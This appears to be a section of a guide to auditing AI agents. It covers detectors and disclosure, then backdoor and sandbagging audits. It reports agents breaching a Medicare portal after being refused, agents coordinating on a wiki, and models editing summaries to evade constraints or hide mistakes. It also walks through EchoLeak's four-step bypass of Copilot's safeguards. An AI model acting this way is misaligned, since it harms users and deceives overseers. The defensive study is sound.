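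Several things remained uncertain. The agents had used other message boards, and the data lacked a small part of their activity. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the researchers pointed out gaps in an earlier draft. Many runs ended together early on July 12, and the researchers don't know why. The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", and spent about $400,000 in credits on it. They also changed some of their interpretations. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

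The researchers' assignment excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it was published and didn't check its claims. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the researchers' report and limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

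The biggest open question is why the agents behaved this way. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR calls for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and expects a full one to take weeks or months. According to OpenAI's report, the research model was in training while agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet through Artifactory, so it may have learned then that this worked. Testing this would require the training run records, which the outside researchers had no mandate to examine.

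## Detecting attacks in live use, then reporting and repairing the flaws

Good records helped investigators understand the Hugging Face attack, but only after it was over. To limit the damage of an attack, somebody has to notice it early, tell whoever can fix the flaw, and check that the fix works. The dishonest seller from earlier uses a delivery note to instruct the email agent to ask customers for customs charges. Suppose the audit missed this trick, and the seller has now attached the note to forty orders.

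### What each kind of detector can see

The retailer can place detectors at several points between the arriving text and the outgoing reply.

| Detector | What it reads | Would it notice the delivery note? |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Emails, notes and tool results, before the model gets them | Probably, if the note resembles known injections, but not if it looks like a normal shipping instruction |
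| Output filter or classifier | The reply, before the customer gets it | Yes, if it looks for bank details |
| Rules on tool calls | The tool, its arguments and the account | No, because the agent opens the right record and writes to the right customer |
| Anomaly detection | Patterns over many conversations | Yes, once several replies contain the same account number |
| A second model reading the run | The agent's actions, and its reasoning if the provider supplies it | Possibly, since it can compare the reply with the customer's question |

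An input classifier is a model trained to label text as hostile or harmless. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, had one when researchers attacked it in early 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got past the classifier by wording their instructions as a request to the human recipient. A delivery note that asks "the customer-service team" to mention customs charges might get past a classifier in the same way.

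Rules on tool calls are easier to measure, as in the small test of Aegis described earlier, but no such rule would stop the delivery note.

OpenAI has combined anomaly detection with models that read conversations. Its AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether the model's behaviour caused the change. Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour by the model. This helps in deciding what to read first, but if 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations contains a problem, only about 1 in 500 of the selected ones does. The method can also miss fraud, because a defrauded customer may not become upset until the parcel fails to arrive.

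A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can sometimes catch a plan before the agent acts on it, but what models write about their own work is becoming less reliable. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes 27 instances in which an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its work so it could disregard its normal constraints. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol also altered summaries to hide mistakes from users. The retailer's monitor should therefore read the recorded tool calls as well as the agent's account of them.

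Detectors also miss what happens on other organizations' computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the service's computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. If the retailer's agent runs on a supplier's computers, the retailer needs the supplier's logs of outgoing requests.

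A buyer of a detector would want to know how many attacks it catches on a current agent and how many harmless messages it flags. Good figures for either are scarce, which is consistent with the lack of trusted monitoring methods that Rao and colleagues reported. If a vendor tested its detector only on its own collection of attacks, the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a seller who rewrites the note until it gets through.

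### One real alert in 1,050

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags only 1% of harmless messages, and that 1 message in 100,000 is hostile. With *s* for the catch rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the hostile share, the chance that an alert is real is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.0099999) ≈ 0.00095.

About 1 in 1,050 flagged messages is an attack. Out of 100,000 messages, one is an attack, which the detector will probably catch, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless messages.

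If the retailer receives 5,000 emails a day, an employee has about 50 alerts to read. At three minutes each, this takes two and a half hours a day, and a real attack turns up about once every three weeks. That workload is manageable for a retailer, but a provider handling 100 million messages a day would get a million alerts. Reading them would take 50,000 hours, the daily work of about 7,000 people.

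The number of attacks caught also depends on the employee who reads the alerts. Somebody who has dismissed 1,000 alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one, even if it is a real attack. If the detector flags 95% of attacks and the employee recognises 70% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. The auditor can measure the employee's recognition rate by slipping known attacks into the queue.

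Improving the catch rate barely helps with the workload. Even if a detector caught every attack, only about one in 1,000 alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. By the rule for clean tests given earlier, the vendor would have to test more than 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to support a claim of that rate.

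The hostile share is a guess, and it changes. If a fraud gang sends 500 hostile emails in one night, the same detector produces about 475 real alerts and 50 false ones. The retailer should also watch the number of alerts, because even before anyone reads them, a jump from 50 to 525 is a strong signal of an attack.

### Layering detectors

A second detector can remove many of the false alarms, depending on how the retailer combines the two. In the table, the second detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless messages. The last row is for a different kind of detector, a rule that flags any request for a record that doesn't belong to the sender. In that row, 60% of attacks involve such a request, and so does 1 harmless email in 10,000, perhaps from somebody asking about a spouse's order. All the rates are invented for illustration.

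| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alerts per 100,000 messages | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 95% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Alert if either flags, with independent errors | 99.5% | 1,990 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Alert only if both flag, with independent errors | 85.5% | 10 | 1 in 13 |
| Alert only if both flag, but the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 85.5% | 300 | 1 in 350 |
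| Rule on tool calls alone | 60% | 10 | 1 in 18 |

The independence assumption is doubtful for two detectors that read the same text. An angry customer who pastes a scam message into an email to ask whether it is genuine will probably set off both. A text classifier and a rule on tool calls are less likely to make the same mistakes, so they work better together. The rule is also useful alone, even though it misses 40% of the attacks.

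The assumption that safeguards fail independently is also wrong when the attacker adapts. If four safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks independently, 1 attack in 10,000 would get through all of them. But an attacker who can test the safeguards one at a time only has to solve four separate problems, as the researchers who attacked Copilot did.

The best detector for the delivery note is a narrow filter that holds every reply containing an unknown account number until an employee has read it. This can work because the agent almost never has a good reason to send a customer bank details that don't belong to the retailer. Suppose the filter holds a reply, and the employee opens the order, finds the note and blocks the seller. The employee then needs to search the audit trail for the same account number and for other notes from the seller, because some replies may have gone out before the filter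 existed or with a phone number instead.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days from access to notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since access |
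|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email in a daily check of the mailbox | 84 |
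| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability, with help from penetration testers | 88 |

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The defence minister said that the portal held only aggregated data, so the harm was small (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

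Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the break-in at the time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found it in a review of past activity covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which the company had begun after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the break-in might have stayed unknown for much longer. The portal had blocked some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way round. A run of blocked requests followed by a success can be a useful signal, but public websites get so much automated probing that an alert for every blocked request would soon overwhelm the staff who read them. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

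Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time, but the agency needed far less than a full investigation to start protecting its server. Its own staff confirmed the flaw within five days of the email.

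The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so the case can't show how often a customer-service agent would do this. But it suggests measuring detection, notification and response separately. The retailer's auditor could plant a harmless imitation of the delivery-note attack and time how long staff take to notice it, then email a flaw report to the security mailbox on a Friday evening and see when someone reads it.

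### Where to send the report

Coordinated disclosure is an established process for handling software vulnerabilities. The finder reports the flaw privately to the supplier, the supplier repairs it, and then they publish the details. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everybody affected refer to the same problem.

The Medicare case involved two flaws that different organisations had to fix. The portal's server ran commands from strangers, an ordinary vulnerability that Services Australia could repair. The agent carried on after being refused, and only OpenAI could change that behaviour. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" by email to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. That mailbox is suitable for a researcher who has found a flaw in a website, but a company whose own agent has already exploited the flaw should also telephone somebody. The news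 took nine days to get from the mailbox to the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

Behavioural flaws have no comparable route. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, lists the Medicare case as incident 1707, but such an entry only identifies an event and doesn't help other organisations check whether their own agents have the same weakness.

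On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. The third track, for complex cases, has no fixed limit. It includes cases in which the company may have to notify an outsider, so it covers cases like the Medicare breach.

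The framework is voluntary and OpenAI applies it to itself, but it improves on the company's earlier practice, which OpenAI called "ad hoc". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI says the industry has no common standard for such disclosures, and the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

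An earlier case shows why criteria are hard to write. OpenAI agents had filled a German wiki with messages to one another. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, according to outside researchers cited by Fortune (2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organisations linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found out. OpenAI confirmed the incident only later. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

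Outsiders who find flaws have a harder time than employees. At the workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reported on, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protection covers security testing of software, but that laws need to explicitly cover research into other AI problems, such as bias and harmful outputs. He also called for a process for disclosing flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes one in which researchers use a standard form for flaw reports, and developers run disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. The paper also proposes shared infrastructure for passing a report to every developer the flaw might affect.

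That last part would matter most for the delivery note. The retailer can block the seller and filter the replies. The company that supplied the agent software may be passing sellers' notes to the model without marking them as untrusted, and the model's developer may be able to make the model less likely to follow instructions in such text. Other retailers using the same software are probably exposed too, and the auditor can't know who they are. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about incidents and threats second in importance among all their priorities, five places above auditing protocols. They ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness.

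### EchoLeak, an AI flaw with a CVE number

Some AI flaws can be reported and repaired like other software flaws. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a stranger steal a company's data by sending one email. Researchers at Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack in four steps, each of which defeated a safeguard.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like a normal business request, asking for confidential project information and telling the reader not to mention the email. Microsoft's classifier lets it through.
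2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows its instructions and puts confidential data into a web address in the answer. An output filter removes links written in the usual format, but it misses a second format in which the address stands on a separate line.
3. The answer uses that address for an image. The employee's software tries to load images automatically, so nobody has to click.
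4. The software loads images only from approved domains. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which fetches the attacker's address with the data in it.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and did not reproduce the attack, so some of their conclusions about Microsoft's filters are inferences.

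Coordinated disclosure worked well here, partly because the attack had an obvious victim, a clear loss and a single supplier that controlled every component. The public record gives little detail, though. The entry for *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, contains only one descriptive sentence, a category ("command injection"), a score and a product name without a version number. Customers of installed software can check whether their version is affected, but a company using Copilot has no version to check and must trust Microsoft that the repair is in place.

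### Two severity scores for one flaw

Companies use severity scores to decide what to repair first. The usual system, CVSS, gives a flaw a number from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and what damage results. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high).

Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the settings behind the lower score. They describe an attack over the network that is easy to carry out, needs no account and no action by the user, and causes a serious loss of confidentiality but no other damage. In version 3.1 of CVSS, these settings give

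impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The unrounded sum is 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. The settings also leave the "scope" unchanged, which means the damage stays within the flawed component. If an assessor decides that the damage spreads to another component, the score rises to 8.6. Adding a small loss of integrity, which covers tampering with data, raises it to 9.3. An assistant like Copilot connects the mailbox, the file store and the chat window, and two competent assessors can easily disagree about whether these count as one component or several.

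The delivery note is even harder to score. The seller needs an account, and the fraud works only when a customer asks a question. The agent discloses no secrets and changes no stored data, so one assessor might find no impact and score the flaw at 0. Another might treat the false reply as a complete loss of integrity, which gives 5.7 with the scope unchanged. Neither score would reflect the money customers lose.

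The CVSS base score also has no setting for an attack's success rate. Attack complexity can only be "low" or "high", so a note that works every time and one that works once in thirty tries may get the same score. The auditor should therefore report the measured rate, the number of attempts and the likely loss next to any CVSS score.

### Why a fix is often not a patch

Unlike an SQL injection flaw, the weakness that the delivery note exploits has no faulty line of code to replace. The model's developer could train the model further on hostile notes, but this would change weights that the model also uses for everything else. The retailer could instead put a filter in front of the model, but any hostile note that passed the filter could fool the model as easily as before.

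A repaired weakness can return in another form, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024. Hidden instructions in an email made Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and include a link in its answer that sent the information to the attacker when the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Six months later, the EchoLeak researchers again used an email to make Copilot put private data into a web address, this time without the user having to click anything.

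Microsoft disclosed two more command-injection flaws in Copilot products in October 2025, after the EchoLeak repair. INCIBE lists both with a score of 9.3 (*CVE-2025-59252*, 2025; *CVE-2025-59286*, 2025). Each record describes its flaw in only one sentence, too little to show whether these attacks also began with an email or otherwise resembled EchoLeak.

A broader fix can remove more variants, but it can also remove useful functions. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its assistant Q for Business by no longer displaying links. The retailer could do the same, but customers would lose the links to the courier's tracking page. Retraining has side effects that are harder to see, and nobody may notice them until parcels go missing. For example, a model trained to disregard instructions in delivery notes may also start ignoring "leave the parcel with the neighbour".

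Reddy and Gujral compare eight possible defences against the steps of EchoLeak. They expect limits on outgoing requests to stop the final theft, and expect marking outside text as untrusted to fail at that step. The comparison is best read as informed opinion, because they call it theoretical and state that they ran no experiments, although one sentence refers to "our tests". EchoLeak got past a limit on outgoing requests because one approved service would fetch any address it received, so such limits need testing too.

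The most dependable repair for the delivery note is to stop sellers from writing free text that the agent can read. Sellers could instead choose from a menu of standard instructions, and the auditor could test that restriction by trying to submit anything else. If sellers won't accept the menu, the retailer has to keep the free text, add a filter and test whether the attack still works often enough to matter.

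### Retesting a system that gives varying answers

A regression test checks that an old fault has not returned after a change. For ordinary software, the test can be a single input with one correct output, but a test for the email agent needs much more.

| Part of the test | For the delivery note |
|---|---|
| The original attack, sent by the original route | The seller's exact note, uploaded through the sellers' web page |
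| New variants that the people building the fix haven't seen | Other languages, a phone number instead of an account number, instructions split over two notes |
| Harmless look-alikes | Real notes from overseas sellers about customs duty |
| Ordinary work | Questions about parcels, returns and refunds |
| A fixed configuration | The same model, prompts, filters and sampling settings before and after, apart from the fix |
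| A number of runs and a pass limit, chosen beforehand | For example, no successes in 299 runs |
| A scorer with known error rates | A search for account numbers, plus a person reading the doubtful replies |

The number of runs matters most when the original attack worked only occasionally. Suppose the seller's note succeeded 12 times in 200 attempts before the repair, or 6% of the time. A retest of ten runs would miss the flaw 54% of the time even if the retailer had changed nothing. The tester needs 49 runs to bring that chance below 5%. But if the fix only lowered the success rate to 1%, a 49-run retest would still miss the flaw 61% of the time. To exclude a rate of 1% at the usual 95% confidence, the tester needs 299 runs in a row without a successful attack.

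Those 299 runs cover only one note, so each variant needs its own runs. The test also needs a similar number of harmless look-alikes. If sellers attach 2,000 notes a day and the new filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of them, ten orders a day will reach the agent without their instructions. A test with 50 look-alikes would probably miss this.

Reddy and Gujral recommend turning discovered failures into "regression tests and training data", which is good advice as long as the two sets don't overlap. If the developer trains the model on the seller's note and then tests it on the same note, a pass may mean only that the model has learned to recognise that note. The auditor should keep some variants secret and replace them once anyone working on the fix has seen them.

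The retailer should rerun the test whenever the model, prompt or filter changes. If it also reruns the test on a schedule, it can use the sequential methods described earlier. If 2 of 300 runs with the new variants still succeed, the auditor shouldn't mark the finding as fixed. Reporting a reduction from 6% to about 0.7% would also be misleading, because the 6% was measured with the original note and the 0.7% with the variants. For a fair comparison, the tester has to run the variants against the old configuration too. Until that comparison is ready, an employee should keep reading every held reply that contains an unknown account number.

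## Inspecting the model itself, and the access this requires

A tester can find the delivery-note fraud by sending the agent enough delivery notes, but other flaws are much harder to find from outside. Suppose the retailer switches its email agent to an openly published model that a stranger has trained further for customer service and given a backdoor. The agent handles every email well unless the subject line contains the words "amber turnstile", in which case it looks up other customers' records and leaks them.

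### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. If a tester sends 300,000 emails, each containing 100 different phrases picked at random, the emails cover at most 30 million phrases, or 1.2% of the total. For a three-word trigger, the chance of hitting it falls to about one in four million. Realistic test emails would cover fewer phrases, because customers keep using the same ones. Even the 300,000 clean trials in the earlier calculation would therefore be weak evidence against this backdoor.

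Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says that backdoored models "behave normally under almost all conditions". It adds that Anthropic tried a range of safety training methods and failed to remove the backdoor behaviour.

Some triggers are easier to set off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents that leak data through their tools when certain words appear together. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time on three models. Two-word triggers fired on 0.2% to 0.3% of 5,000 ordinary queries, so 1,000 ordinary test emails might set off such a backdoor two or three times. The tester would then have to notice the leak, which may be visible only in the tool calls. The models' scores on a general chat benchmark fell by less than 1%, too little to raise suspicion.

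### What each level of access permits

An auditor who can't guess the trigger can look for traces of it inside the model. How thoroughly they can search depends on their access. The table adapts a scheme from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), and its last column applies the scheme to the email agent.

| Access | What it permits | Use against the "amber turnstile" backdoor |
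|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error | Guessing phrases |
| Output probabilities (a form of grey-box) | Attacks guided by near misses | Seeing whether a phrase makes a leak more likely, even if none occurs |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't show | Checking whether a little training exposes hidden behaviour |
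| Weights and activations (white-box) | Attacks that calculate which change to the input would help most, and study of the model's internal states | Running a backdoor scanner |
| Training data and documents (outside-the-box) | Tracing a fault to its source, and seeing what the developer already tested | Searching the data for poisoned examples |

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Papers define the labels in brackets differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues group it with white-box methods. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do.

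Query access also varies. A developer can let an auditor query a version without refusal training, read the model's raw reasoning, or switch off the filters. Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, but an auditor with these options learns much more than a customer using the finished product.

### The argument against query-only audits

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that an auditor who can only query a model can't try every possible input. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and guessing is an unreliable way to find backdoors. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also fix only the problems they cover. If the system includes a filter, a query-only auditor can't study it separately from the model. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much either, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answers.

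White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a flaw is absent. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who can only query the model is limited to comparing examples, but one with access to its activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier succeeds, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics, although the classifiers may have been too weak.

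Part of the argument for white-box access is true by definition, since an auditor who holds the weights can also send queries. But today's white-box tools don't necessarily find more than queries alone in the limited time of an audit. Casper and colleagues only surveyed techniques, but later researchers ran a contest between auditors with different access.

### Teams searching for planted faults

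In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. The exercise also included no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often teams would report a hidden objective where there was none.

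In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game, which tested whether auditors could spot a model that hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two performed badly unless the input contained a password, a kind of backdoor in reverse. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as overusing double negatives.

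The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and inspect activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two bad models and flagging all three harmless ones as bad. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

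Casper and colleagues were right that queries would not be enough in the test by Taylor and colleagues. The opposing team had trained the bad models to imitate a weaker model, and their answers looked genuine. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, detected signs of deception in one of them, but double negatives also triggered it. Training worked best, and a single correct example was enough to make every bad model perform at full strength. Some harmless models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues say that one auditing team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

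### Fifty-six models with a known fault

*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, producing 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, searched each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each search with ten guesses. A search succeeded if any guess was right.

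| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | Queries | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation | Queries | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply with chosen words | Queries | 51.6% |
| "Honesty" steering, which alters activations | Activations | 22.3% |

In the three best results, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the four groups of models. They made little difference on another group and did slightly worse than ordinary chat on the other two.

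One planted fault closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it produced messages from fictional users at Anthropic. With this method, the investigator found the fault in 15 of 16 searches on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could likewise have the email agent's model write hundreds of customer emails and look for odd phrases that recur.

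These results weaken the case for white-box access but do not refute it. The investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, which was directly related to the fault, but the investigator's questions remained general ones about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same output.

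The way the fault was planted affected success about as much as the choice of tool. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Since every model had a planted fault, the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a clean model.

### Scanning for a trigger

Backdoor scanners look for something narrower and have more success. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples.

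1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often recites poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score, γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*. *A* measures how much attention the model pays to the piece while reading the rest of the prompt, *H* how unpredictable the output is, and *D* how likely the model's normal reply remains. The Greek letters are weights. A real trigger tends to lower all three measures, so the scanner keeps the ten pieces with the lowest scores.
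4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the rule given earlier for clean tests, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. False alarms are fairly easy to check here because the scanner outputs a phrase that the auditor can try.

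If 1 in 100 published models had a fixed-sentence backdoor of this kind, a clean scan would lower the chance that a particular model has one to about 1 in 800. Somebody would have to adapt the last step of the scan before using it on the email agent. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured repeated text and insecure code, but a scan for leaked records would need a measure based on tool calls.

The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter, in any wording. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test didn't cover the scanner's later steps, but they would have had little relevant text to work with.

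Other triggers may never appear as a phrase in one message. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to who is speaking and cites others whose trigger is spread over a conversation. In one case, the trigger is fine-tuning the model. A retailer could scan a published model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own correspondence. The scan should therefore cover the model the retailer finally deploys.

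### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model carries some risk, and Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids it. The method subtracts the weights of the trusted original model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because even two harmless fine-tuned versions of one model rank the tokens similarly. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from several clean fine-tuned versions:

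*z* = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores.

The token "ledger" had the highest *z* out of 49,152 for the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then acted as the attacker, training models with a penalty for a high score. All eight escaped detection, and their backdoors still worked every time.

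The method may not work on larger models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. The researchers found that weight analysis was fast but became much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger worked better but needed far more computing. They call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Microsoft's results suggest this is too pessimistic for fixed phrases in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but nobody has shown the same for the largest models.

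Khilar summarises proofs that somebody who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor, even one who has all the weights. The proofs cover particular kinds of network, and Khilar lists no language models among them. If an attacker can only poison the training data, the backdoor may be easier to find.

An auditor could also try to detect the trigger when it is used, rather than find it in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, linear probes on backdoored test models ranked a triggered input above a normal one more than 99% of the time, and some had been trained without any example of the trigger. If the retailer runs the model on its own servers, it could run such a probe on every email. The double negatives in the sandbagging game suggest that probes would do worse against an attacker who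 prepares for them.

### Do planted faults predict natural ones?

Nearly all these figures come from faults that researchers planted. This is fairly realistic for backdoors, since a real attacker would plant one too, though perhaps one designed to evade the published scanners. It is less realistic for unintended faults, some of which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans, such as an image model learning to associate cows with grass. The email agent's model might have learned from old correspondence to do whatever anyone who signs as "Head Office" asks. An attacker could exploit that like a planted trigger, but Microsoft's scanner would have no poisoned examples to extract.

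The way researchers train their test models also affects audit results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published test models, each with a hidden decision rule such as when to buy a car. The published versions had lost about 14% of the original model's score on a chat benchmark. One white-box tool, the logit lens, reads a model's unfinished prediction from its inner layers. It tended to help an auditor recover the hidden rule more when the model had regained more general ability in retraining. In a separate set of 19 models, the tool's performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge scores.

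Damaged test models can make a tool look worse than it would on a healthy model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that test models can also make a tool look better than it would on a model with natural faults, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues think their models could be either harder or easier to catch than real ones. Because the error could go in either direction, an auditor can't simply reduce the planted-fault figures by a fixed amount. Nobody can calculate what share of a large model's natural faults a tool finds, because nobody has a complete list of those faults.

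### Letting auditors in without losing the model

Developers have good reasons to limit access besides the risk of weight theft. Even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, according to Charnock and colleagues, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry trade secrets from one to another. A leaked list of weaknesses in the filters would help attackers. Training data can contain private correspondence, so a retailer that has trained a model on its customers' emails has the same concern about giving its own auditor access to that data.

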